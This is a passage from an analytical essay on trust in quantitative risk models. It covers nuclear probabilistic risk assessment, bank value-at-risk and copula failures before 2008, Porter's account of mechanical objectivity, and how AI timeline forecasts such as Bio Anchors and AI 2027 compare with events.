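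US reactors had then accumulated about 400 reactor-years of operation. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by that time was about 2%. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, but one event was not enough to determine by how much.

### Back into regulation

By the early 1980s, the technique was known as *probabilistic risk assessment*, and the General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* called it "an emerging aid" to regulation. In February 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued draft guidance on how regulators could use it. A later assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, compared with two in the 1975 study. In 1989 the NRC formed a special committee to review NUREG-1150, the kind of scrutiny that Lewis's group had found lacking. A University of Idaho textbook states that no US nuclear facility can now get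 an operating licence without a comprehensive risk assessment. The NRC's own history, Bartel (2016), *WASH-1400*, presents the 1975 study as having introduced risk assessment to reactor regulation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that plant assessments ignore damage from ageing and assume that reactor vessels cannot fail and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. These objections concern what modellers put into the trees, so more careful arithmetic would not answer them.

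### The estimate and the record

There have now been enough reactor-years for a rough test of the headline number. The table covers pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors, the two types the team studied. It leaves out Chernobyl, whose reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite to keep the chain reaction going. The reactor-years are approximate.

| Record | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Melts that happened |
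|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 |
| United States, to date | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World, to date | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4 |

Three of the four melts happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and a tsunami flooded its backup generators. If the four melts were independent, the chance of four or more under the team's estimate would be less than 1%. If we count Fukushima as one accident, there have been two accidents, and the chance of at least two is about 17%. The estimate therefore looks too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, which is around the edge of the team's stated uncertainty. Science Applications' view that the risk was probably much lower fits the record less well. The comparison is imperfect because the team studied two American reactors, and operators around the world changed their plants and training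 after Three Mile Island.

The team was right that a meltdown would usually cause no early deaths from radiation, since neither accident caused any. Their worst-case estimates were much less accurate. They put the largest possible property damage at about $14 billion, or roughly $60 billion in 2016 dollars, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination after Fukushima would cost over $100 billion. That figure covers three reactors and some losses that the team did not count, but by their estimate, an accident at least as costly as their worst case was very unlikely to happen within 15,000 reactor-years.

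Fukushima also shows a weakness in the ranking, because the team had judged that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk. Lewis and his colleagues thought the earthquake calculation was wrong, partly because it used the same averaging method as the control rod calculation. They also listed tsunamis among the common causes that plants should guard against directly. The ranking was much better for failures inside the plant, where engineers had records of how often pumps and valves broke.

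Carlsmith's six premises about AI are like a single path through an event tree, but none of them has such a record. His estimate is therefore closer to the team's figure for earthquakes than to its figures for pumps. A funder could still follow the NRC's 1979 rule and use the model only to compare options, such as whether a grant to make alignment easier would reduce the estimated risk more than a grant to limit the damage from failures. She would also need to check whether the answer holds with different inputs and after adding routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

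## Bank risk models before the 2008 crisis

By the 2000s, regulators let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is the amount a bank can lose before its lenders lose money. Many of these models failed in 2007 and 2008. The banks' task had seemed easier than that of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened, because banks could compare each trading day's forecast with the actual result.

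### Value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely in a given period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $100 million, the bank should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days in a 250-day year. Bankers call each such day a *breach*.

The Swiss bank UBS explained in its annual report for 2007 that it calculated what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past five years. That gives about 1,250 results, and the one-day 99% VaR is roughly the thirteenth worst. The method assumes that markets will keep behaving as they did in those years. UBS thought five years would usually include both calm and turbulent periods, but the five years to mid-2007 contained nothing like the collapse in mortgage securities that followed.

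According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, UBS had 16 VaR breaches in the third quarter of 2007, when it should have had fewer than one. Credit Suisse had seven. Bear Stearns used a 95% VaR, which should produce about three a quarter, and had ten. Lehman Brothers also used a 95% VaR and had the expected three, but it went bankrupt a year later.

The breaches were UBS's first since 1998. A correct model would have produced about 20 in that time, so UBS's VaR had been too high on ordinary days before it was far too low in the crisis. Regulators were looking for VaR that was too low. Under the international Basel rules, which *Forecasting Value-at-Risk with Time-Varying Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis* (2012) describes, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own VaR multiplied by a factor that rose with the number of breaches in the past 250 days. A bank with four or fewer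 breaches got the lowest factor. This test is weak even when markets don't change, because a model that produces twice as many breaches as it should will still pass about 44% of the time.

UBS's unusual positions were only part of the problem. *Backtesting Lambda Value at Risk* (2016) reports that losses exceeded a 99% VaR based on past data an average of 3.42 times in 2006, fairly close to the expected 2.5, and 11.58 times in 2008.

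VaR also leaves out how bad the worst days are. Suppose a trader insures companies against an event that has a one in 200 chance of happening on any day and would cost him $1 billion. His 99% VaR is zero, because he loses nothing on 99.5% of days.

UBS had a position somewhat like this. It owned about $50 billion of the safest slices of *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), which are bundles of debts that a bank divides into slices and sells to investors. The top slice loses money only after losses have wiped out the slices below it. Many of the debts in UBS's bundles depended on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit.

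The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS regarded these slices as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in important internal risk reports. Managers also saw only net figures, which left out any position that UBS considered hedged, even when the hedge covered just the first 2–4% of losses. On a $100 million position, such a hedge pays at most $4 million. UBS eventually wrote down $42.8 billion in total. About $21.7 billion of that was on its top slices, over 40% of what it had held in them.

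### The safest slice

A bundle of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, shows why so many people thought the top slice was almost riskless. Suppose the top slice loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of this is about 1 in 50 million. But if a recession or a fall in house prices can hurt them all at once, it is far more likely, even though the average number of defaults is still five.

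The *Gaussian copula* describes the shared cause with a single number. In its simplest form, each borrower has a score that determines whether they default:

score = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (the borrower's own luck).

Both terms in brackets are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if their score falls below −1.645, which has a 5% chance. The correlation ρ determines how much of their scores borrowers have in common. When ρ is 0.3 and the economy is two standard deviations worse than average, each borrower's chance of default rises from 5% to about 26%. The table shows the probability that the top slice loses money.

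| Correlation (ρ) | Each mortgage has a 5% chance of default | Each mortgage has a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000002% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 16% |

In the first column, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 makes a loss about 300,000 times more likely. Doubling the default rate also makes a loss much more likely. A modeller who assumes a 5% default rate and no correlation when the true values are 10% and 0.3 will call a slice riskless even though it has a one in seven chance of losing money.

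The rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely it is to be repaid, made errors this large. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* compares their forecasts with the results. Standard & Poor's estimated that a CDO with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. By the agency's own internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate. In the first column of the table, the top slice meets the 0.12% standard only if the correlation is well below 0.1.

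The CDOs depended on the same housing market, so their failures were closer to one very large error by the rating agencies than to hundreds of separate ones. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the agencies' other ratings, but very strong evidence that they had misjudged what the CDOs had in common.

### Models that change what they measure

The models used the wrong correlation, and the loans that lenders sold were also much worse than the models predicted. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, trace part of this second error to how lenders responded to investors.

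Lenders can collect two kinds of information about a borrower. *Hard information*, such as a credit score, is easy to record and pass on. *Soft information*, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower is about to lose her job, is not. A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to collect both. But loan buyers see only the hard information, so a lender who sells the loan gets the same price without the soft information and stops collecting it. The borrowers who receive loans at a given credit score then become riskier as a group, and a model based on credit scores starts to underestimate their risk.

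About 35% of subprime loans were sold to investors as securities in 1997–2000 and about 70% in later years. Over the same period, lenders came to rely much more on hard information. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

Rajan and his colleagues then fitted a default model, similar in approach to one that Standard & Poor's used, to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Its forecast for 2006 loans was 25.5 percentage points too low. Refitting the model with data up to 2005 reduced the 2006 error to 15.1 points, so regular updating helped but did not keep up with the change.

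Falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors. It was already too optimistic about loans made in 2001–2004, when prices were rising, and about half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues refitted it and allowed for later changes in house prices. The errors were also largest where soft information matters most, among borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to some of the early loans and tested it on others from 1999 and 2000, when selling loans was less common, its average error was about zero.

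This is persuasive evidence that lenders' incentives mattered, though not that they explain everything. Models of mortgage default have also failed in a period when private firms, as opposed to government-backed agencies, issued hardly any mortgage securities. The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. A statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour, and a policy based on the relationship may cause that change. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) stress that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the variables investors saw, even when other variables showed that the borrower was a poor risk.

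METR's time horizons could have the same problem. If AI companies train their systems on tasks like METR's because investors watch the chart, the horizon may grow faster than the systems' ability to do other work, and forecasts based on it that were once accurate will become too early.

Banks had an even more direct reason to distort their own models, because a lower estimate of risk meant a lower capital requirement. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its VaR more often in the following quarter. Banks seem to have understated their risk when they had less capital to absorb losses. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany after regulators began letting banks set capital with their own credit models. The banks systematically underestimated defaults, and those that gained more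 from low estimates underestimated them by more. A model can therefore pass its statistical checks when a bank adopts it and become unreliable once money depends on its output.

Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, thought this was a reason to prefer simpler measures. Banks report *risk-weighted* capital ratios, which count safe assets less than risky ones. Under the rules UBS describes, an unsecured loan to a company counts in full, while a claim on a bank in a rich country counts for 20%. A bank with $5 of capital and $100 of assets therefore has a ratio of 5% if all its assets are unsecured company loans, and 25% if they are all claims on banks in rich countries. Its *leverage ratio*, capital divided by total assets, is 5% in both cases.

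In the 2012 speech "The dog and the frisbee", written with Vasileios Madouros, Haldane looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio significantly distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. Although UBS survived with government help, it fits the pattern. At the end of 2006, its main risk-weighted ratio was 11.9%, nearly three times the minimum, but its capital was less than 2% of its total assets.

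Haldane's result resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights can do as well as fitted ones when there are few past cases. But leverage may have predicted failure well partly because regulators weren't relying on it. Few of these banks faced a strict leverage limit, so they had little reason to manipulate the ratio. If leverage were the only rule, a bank could still meet it after replacing its government bonds with riskier assets.

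### Whether bankers believed the formula

The Gaussian copula became notorious after the crisis. *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), an article in *Wired*, described how David X. Li's formula made complicated bundles of debt easy to value, made many people rich, and became so entrenched that people largely ignored warnings about its limitations.

Drawing on documents and 114 interviews with people in the market, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) report in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* that many modellers at investment banks knew the copula described defaults poorly. They could see this in market prices. Traders usually worked backwards from the price of a slice to the correlation that would justify it, and different slices of the same bundle gave different correlations, which could not all be right. Losses in 2005, in what traders called the "correlation crisis", were another warning.

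Banks used the copula anyway because it helped their staff work together. In a companion article, MacKenzie and Spears describe its role in communication, risk control and especially the setting of bonuses. A trader who arranged a ten-year deal wanted credit that year for its expected profit, so he needed a valuation that accountants and risk managers would accept. A better model would not have helped if only he used it. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that all widely used models of this kind help organizations coordinate, and that this was just easier to notice with the copula.

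Anyone interviewed after 2008 had a reason to exaggerate their earlier doubts, but the conflicting correlations support the modellers' account. Banks also kept using the formula after its reputation collapsed. Varma's *The Formula That Killed Wall Street is Alive and Well* cites a Basel Committee on Banking Supervision report, which found that 83% of the banks that used copulas to model operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, still used the Gaussian copula.

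On this account, the model could do harm even though the modellers distrusted it, because their doubts were not passed on with its results. Shareholders and senior managers who read a reported profit cannot tell that the person who calculated the underlying valuation distrusted the formula. Similarly, people who build a model of AI progress may regard it as a rough sketch, while a funder who hears about it secondhand treats its median date as a finding.

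UBS's problem seems to have been that its managers sincerely trusted the bank's risk controls. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that they had knowingly taken enormous risks to earn bonuses, and they kept adding top slices in the second quarter of 2007. UBS's own analysts had published warnings about the subprime market, but even they didn't expect AAA-rated securities to lose value. Holistic judgment would therefore probably not have saved the bank, because nearly everyone else in the market, including the regulators, made the same mistake.

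Formal risk management may have helped some banks during the crisis. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk management function was at large American bank holding companies, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive. Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. Cautious banks may appoint stronger risk officers, so the index might be measuring caution. Still, the result is a reason to consider who can challenge a model as well as how sophisticated the model is.

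### The rules on model risk

American regulators tried to make such challenges routine. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from decisions based on models. The guidance attributed this risk mainly to errors in the model itself and to using a model incorrectly or for the wrong purpose. The second cause is a failure of what Parker calls adequacy for purpose.

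On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central ideas, including the warnings that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that several models can fail together if they share assumptions or data. It also keeps the principle of *effective challenge*, or criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough influence to get the model changed.

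UBS's experience shows why risk warnings need to influence decisions. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that the top slice of a structured security can suddenly stop being safe when the slices below it fail. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun.

The new guidance is looser in some ways. It mainly applies to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so the toy model of time horizons and the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities do not count as models under its definition, though the warning about misuse is still relevant to them.

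### What overreliance meant

In 2008 UBS published its own account of the losses, and *UBS report lists failures in risk management* says that too much reliance on measures such as VaR contributed to them. But trusting the VaR figure less would not have shown managers the $50 billion of slices it left out.

UBS used its value-at-risk (VaR) model to decide which risks to examine, and had few controls that did not depend on it. The bank did not treat the size of its balance sheet as a measure of risk, and set no firm limits on it until mid-2007. Most of its businesses also had no dollar limit on their holdings of such securities. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought such limits would have compensated for the weakness in VaR. Stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad scenario, might have been an independent check, but UBS based them on past market movements as well, and staff rejected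 harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Rejecting those assumptions was an error of human judgment, and it removed a warning that a model could have provided.

A dollar ceiling is crude because it treats safe and dangerous securities alike, and in most years it would have cost UBS some profit. But it would have limited the bank's losses even if nobody knew what was wrong with the model. A funder who uses a model of AI timelines could similarly cap in advance how much of her budget depends on any one date, whatever probability the model assigns to it.

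## Why institutions and readers trust numbers

Banks kept using the Gaussian copula although many of their own modellers distrusted it, partly because accountants and risk managers would accept its results. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt rules of calculation for similar reasons, less because the rules are accurate than because outsiders distrust the officials. People accept the judgment of a secure elite, but a weaker body has to show how it reached its decision. A calculation that seems to leave no room for opinion protects it from accusations of favouritism.

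British actuaries in the nineteenth century had enough standing to resist rules. Parliament wanted to know which insurance companies were sound, because some had collected premiums and then failed. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), experienced actuaries testified that soundness was a matter of judgment and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". American accountants made a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) reports that they had to set up their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, from dictating everything to them.

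### Dams and canals

Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and canals. The book's chapter on the Corps, *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, begins in the 1920s, when people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. The congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major river basins, and the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) notes that the Corps used some cost and benefit figures to control its growing programme. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its costs.

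The result of such a calculation can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the river. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and brings benefits of $4.5 million a year for 50 years. At an interest rate r, the benefits are worth this much today:

present value = $4.5 million × (1 − (1 + r)^−50) ÷ r.

Discounted at 3%, the benefits are worth about $116 million and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.16, so the Corps can build. Raising the rate to 5% cuts the benefits to about $82 million and the ratio to 0.82, so the Corps cannot build.

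Electricity companies saw public dams as unfair competition, and railways saw canals the same way. Both sent representatives to the hearings, who questioned the Corps's interest rates, its forecasts of freight and its failure to allow for how demand for power varies over the day. They rarely won, but the Corps found it much harder to defend decisions that rested on its discretion.

The Army Corps of Engineers, which controlled floods, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which irrigated dry land, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood control and irrigation benefits was supposed to decide which agency got the project. But each agency measured benefits its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than ten years. The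 agencies tried to agree on common methods to avoid more such fights. When negotiation failed, they recruited economists to ground the methods in economic principles.

Porter chose his historical cases, so they can't show how common this motive is. But a survey of managers by See and Clemen fits his account, since organizations that had to answer to the public, the law or their own staff used more quantitative tools. The French state engineers Porter studied also calculated the value of canals and railways, but their prestige let them treat the results more flexibly.

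His thesis explains why officials adopt a formula, but not whether it works. Officials may adopt a formula to protect themselves and still predict better with it. The actuaries claimed that experienced judgment was better than rules, but when Meehl and his successors tested that claim in other fields, formulas usually did at least as well as the experts.

### Mechanical objectivity

Porter calls the ideal behind such rules *mechanical objectivity*, a term he borrowed from the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. Officials achieve it by following fixed rules that give the same answer to anyone who applies them to the same data. "Objective" here means free from personal influence, so an objective answer can still be wrong. If the rules set the rate at 3%, every engineer will approve the dam in the example, even if the right rate is 5%.

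Porter compares this to paying tax. Governments write detailed tax codes because people who had to judge their own fair share would find reasons to pay less. The American Psychological Association's 1974 manual likewise told researchers to treat the result of a significance test like an income tax return. Parapsychologists were among the first in psychology to adopt such tests, because their claims were so suspect that they needed any available evidence of objectivity. Many readers also find forecasts of imminent superintelligence far-fetched, so the forecasters have a similar motive to show calculations, though this motive does not count against the forecasts.

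Models of AI futures are only partly mechanically objective. Anyone who multiplies Carlsmith's six probabilities gets about 5%, but he chose his 40% for alignment difficulty by judgment rather than by rule. A reader who notices the arithmetic but not the guesses may think the result depends much less on his judgment than it does.

### What measuring does to the thing measured

In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens used the term *commensuration* for putting different things on one scale. Commensuration makes comparison easy by turning differences of kind into differences of amount, but it discards whatever does not fit the scale. Some people reject the scale altogether. In another work from 1998, Espeland described a planned dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell Yavapai reservation. Analysts included the harm to the community as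 one factor among several, but many Yavapai denied that their land was something to trade off against other benefits. In 1981 the government chose a plan without the dam.

People also change their behaviour when someone measures it. Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) interviewed staff at American law schools about the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools had responded to the rankings by giving more weight to applicants' test scores, sending brochures to the people who rated their reputation, and sometimes temporarily hiring their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

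A single probability of AI catastrophe is a form of commensuration because it puts extinction and other disasters on one scale. What it includes matters greatly. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study disagreed far less when the question covered more kinds of disaster and a longer period, so someone who heard only one comparison would misjudge how far apart they were.

### Experiments on readers

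If numbers persuade people regardless of content, readers should prefer research that includes nonsensical mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this on 200 American adults who said they had postgraduate degrees, recruited online for 50 cents each. They read two abstracts from real papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job prospects. One of the two, chosen at random, had an added sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

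The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average, calculated from Eriksson's figures.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
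| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 2 to 8 |

The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, a small effect given that the same person's ratings of the two abstracts typically differed by about 20 points anyway. It did not raise ratings among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson reports the same for medicine, but that group had only 16 people, too few to tell. Experience with research reports did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 as among those who had read 10 to 100. He did not test whether mathematical training itself reduces the effect or whether people who choose such degrees differ in some other way.

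Eriksson's result comes from one modest experiment, and a similar finding has not replicated well. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that adding a trivial chart to a description of a drug made people more likely to believe that it worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with a total of 623 people and could not reproduce the effect. In one, some participants saw a bar chart and others saw a sentence repeating the two quantities it showed. The chart did more to help people understand the figures than to persuade them. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, a record of attempts to repeat the 2014 study, lists only Dragicevic and Jansen's work. Cornell University later found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, which is another reason for caution about his results.

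The evidence is stronger for irrelevant neuroscience. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that adding it made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) also found that irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations more satisfying, but adding pictures of brains made no further difference. So the evidence that decoration in general has an effect is weak, but it is somewhat better for technical content that readers can't evaluate.

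Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) found that people took precise numerical answers as a sign of confidence and preferred advice from those who gave them. Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz (2012) found that people treated an estimate as more accurate when it was given in finer units, such as 365 days instead of one year, but not when they doubted that the speaker was being cooperative. "December 2032" may therefore sound more certain than "the early 2030s", even if both summarize the same wide range of simulated dates.

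Forecasters who leave out the range around an estimate to seem more credible probably gain little. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) gave people statistics with or without a numerical range, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly.

### The charge against AI forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superintelligent in 2027 and soon automate the whole economy. It came with five research appendices and simulation code. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited its website.

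The pseudonymous physicist titotal suggested in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that AI 2027 may have spread because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. Titotal thought that the timelines model's structure was barely justified and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. A casual reader who saw the graphs would assume that strong evidence supported the forecast, and some people had based life decisions on it. Titotal objects to presenting a rough model as rigorous research, not to rough models or stories about the future.

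The criticism of the model is much better supported than the claim about why the story spread. Titotal offers no evidence that readers would have believed the story less without the appendices. It was also written by a well-known blogger, Scott Alexander, and the team appeared on popular podcasts. Most visitors probably never opened the code, but knowing it existed could still have reassured them, much as the public heard about the *Reactor Safety Study* through its summary and a press release. Eriksson's participants, by contrast, read the equation that impressed them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust calculations more when they know about them but have not looked at them.

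Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, checked titotal's article for errors before publication. He accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about method. His general defence was that published guesses are clearer than a vague justification. That is a good answer to people who would have preferred no numbers, but a weaker one to titotal, because readers can find a model clear and still overestimate the evidence behind it. One author also joked that this was what peak AI forecasting looked like. Titotal replied that if so, perhaps people should not take forecasting very seriously, which is close to Thompson and Smith's view of misleading forecasts.

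In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a 169-page draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized her approach in a fictional dialogue, and he complained that readers found the report more impressive than the dialogue. He argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report with equations and graphs, and that its author will sincerely reach a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. He told an old story about a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making one chalk mark, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. He thought readers should give no credit for length or format, only for valid steps and final accuracy.

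Length seems to impress people, as it did the professors in Lilien's marketing experiment. But Yudkowsky's story leaves out the main difficulty in judging a forecast. The company learned that the engineer was right because the machine started working. A reader in 2020 could not check a forecast for 2040 like that, and had no obvious way to tell an expert with deep tacit knowledge from a confident person without it. A dialogue can also impress readers unfairly, since its author writes the opponent's lines too.

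His other standard, that the steps be valid, favours explicit models, because a stranger can check steps only if someone has written them down. A commenter made a more practical suggestion. He once had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars, and different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied more than a thousandfold, so he persuaded his bosses to publish that fact and a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number. This would work for AI when the range is that wide, but many funders have to commit money to a programme of fixed length, and they will implicitly choose a date if nobody gives them one.

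### Judgment also asks for trust

The Corps engineers Porter describes adopted calculation to protect themselves, but it also gave their opponents a way to challenge them. Porter notes in a later essay, also called *Trust in Numbers*, that once the Corps had announced its cost-benefit standard, critics could hold it to that standard in hearings and legal actions. A railway opposing a canal could hardly have challenged an engineer's intuition in the same way.

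The harm from discretion tends to fall on people outside the institution. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview by Porter and Florin, Porter imagines a welfare office whose staff decide who deserves help. Even with good intentions, they may favour people near to them, and people who seem different would probably do worst. The actuaries defended their private judgment partly by saying that too much openness would alarm the public. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review for Issues in Science and Technology, links this closed style of regulation to the British government's complacency about "mad cow" disease, including its failure even to create a database of affected cattle.

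Numbers don't guarantee that outsiders can challenge insiders. The electricity companies and railways could pay experts to question the Corps, but a farmer whose land would be flooded probably could not. Outsiders can also check a small model more easily than a large one. The reactor study was too unwieldy for outside experts to review properly, whereas the *AI 2027* timelines model had only about 300 lines of code, which one physicist could examine in their spare time. Numbers don't always settle disputes either. In Washington state's Chehalis Basin, cost-benefit analysis added to the deadlock over flood control, according to an account published by the Cato Institute.

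Porter thinks professionals can temper rules with discretion, and forecasters do this when they adjust a model's output. But the adjustment can escape the scrutiny that the model receives. Titotal could criticize the *AI 2027* simulations in detail, but not the authors' all-things-considered forecast, because they had explained their adjustment only as a subjective allowance for geopolitics and the economy. Lifland was more open with the later AI Futures Model, and gave the size of his adjustment and his reasons for it. One reason was a possible shortage of training data, so a critic who thinks a shortage is unlikely can argue for an earlier date.

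## AI forecasts from models, trend lines and panels, compared with events

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the forecast date is untested. But the report also forecast quantities that researchers have since measured, such as the cost of computing. Some forecasts made by extending a trend line or polling a panel can now be checked too.

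### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

The report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, assumes that companies will be able to build transformative AI once they can afford enough computing power to train it. Training adjusts a system through a huge number of arithmetic operations, and that number measures the computing power used. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

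Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so she relied on six comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". One was the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. Others assumed an AI model about the size of a brain and varied the length of the tasks it would have to practise, from seconds to years. The highest counted the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. The median of her weighted combination is roughly 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training took.

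A simplified version shows how this number becomes a date. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists Cotra's values for the years from 2025. She expected a company to spend $1 billion on its largest training run in 2025, when a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations (a figure from her 2022 update). That comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 25 doublings short of 10³⁵. After that, she expected the price of an operation to halve every 2.5 years and spending to double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would also halve the number of operations needed every 2 to 3.5 years. If we take three years for the algorithms,

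doublings per year = 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.13,

and the company can afford transformative AI after about 22 years, in 2047.

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's full model put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her own median was 2050.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She lowered her estimate of the price of computation because her original reference chip was out of date, and because large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used and kept their chips busier than she had assumed. With these corrections a dollar bought roughly six to thirteen times as much computation, which moves the forecast two or three years earlier in the simplified version of the model. Most of the ten-year move had other causes. Cotra wrote that she had changed her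 mind mainly by thinking and talking more about the question, rather than because of events, and the model's inputs had hardly been tested by then.

### The input that failed

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's inputs with measurements by the research institute Epoch AI. He found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing, although many people in 2020 would have thought her spending forecast absurd. Most progress had come from larger training runs, as she expected, and progress had been fairly smooth.

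The input Cotra got wrong was algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the increase was about 200%. By Alexander's count, *effective compute*, which combines the number of operations with how well algorithms use them, grew 10.7-fold a year in this period instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

The table applies various corrections to the simplified version, one at a time.

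| Change to the simplified version | Year it gives |
|---|---|
| No change | 2047 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 2041 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2035 |
| Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year | 2032 |
| Transformative AI takes 10³⁰ operations, not 10³⁵ | 2032 |

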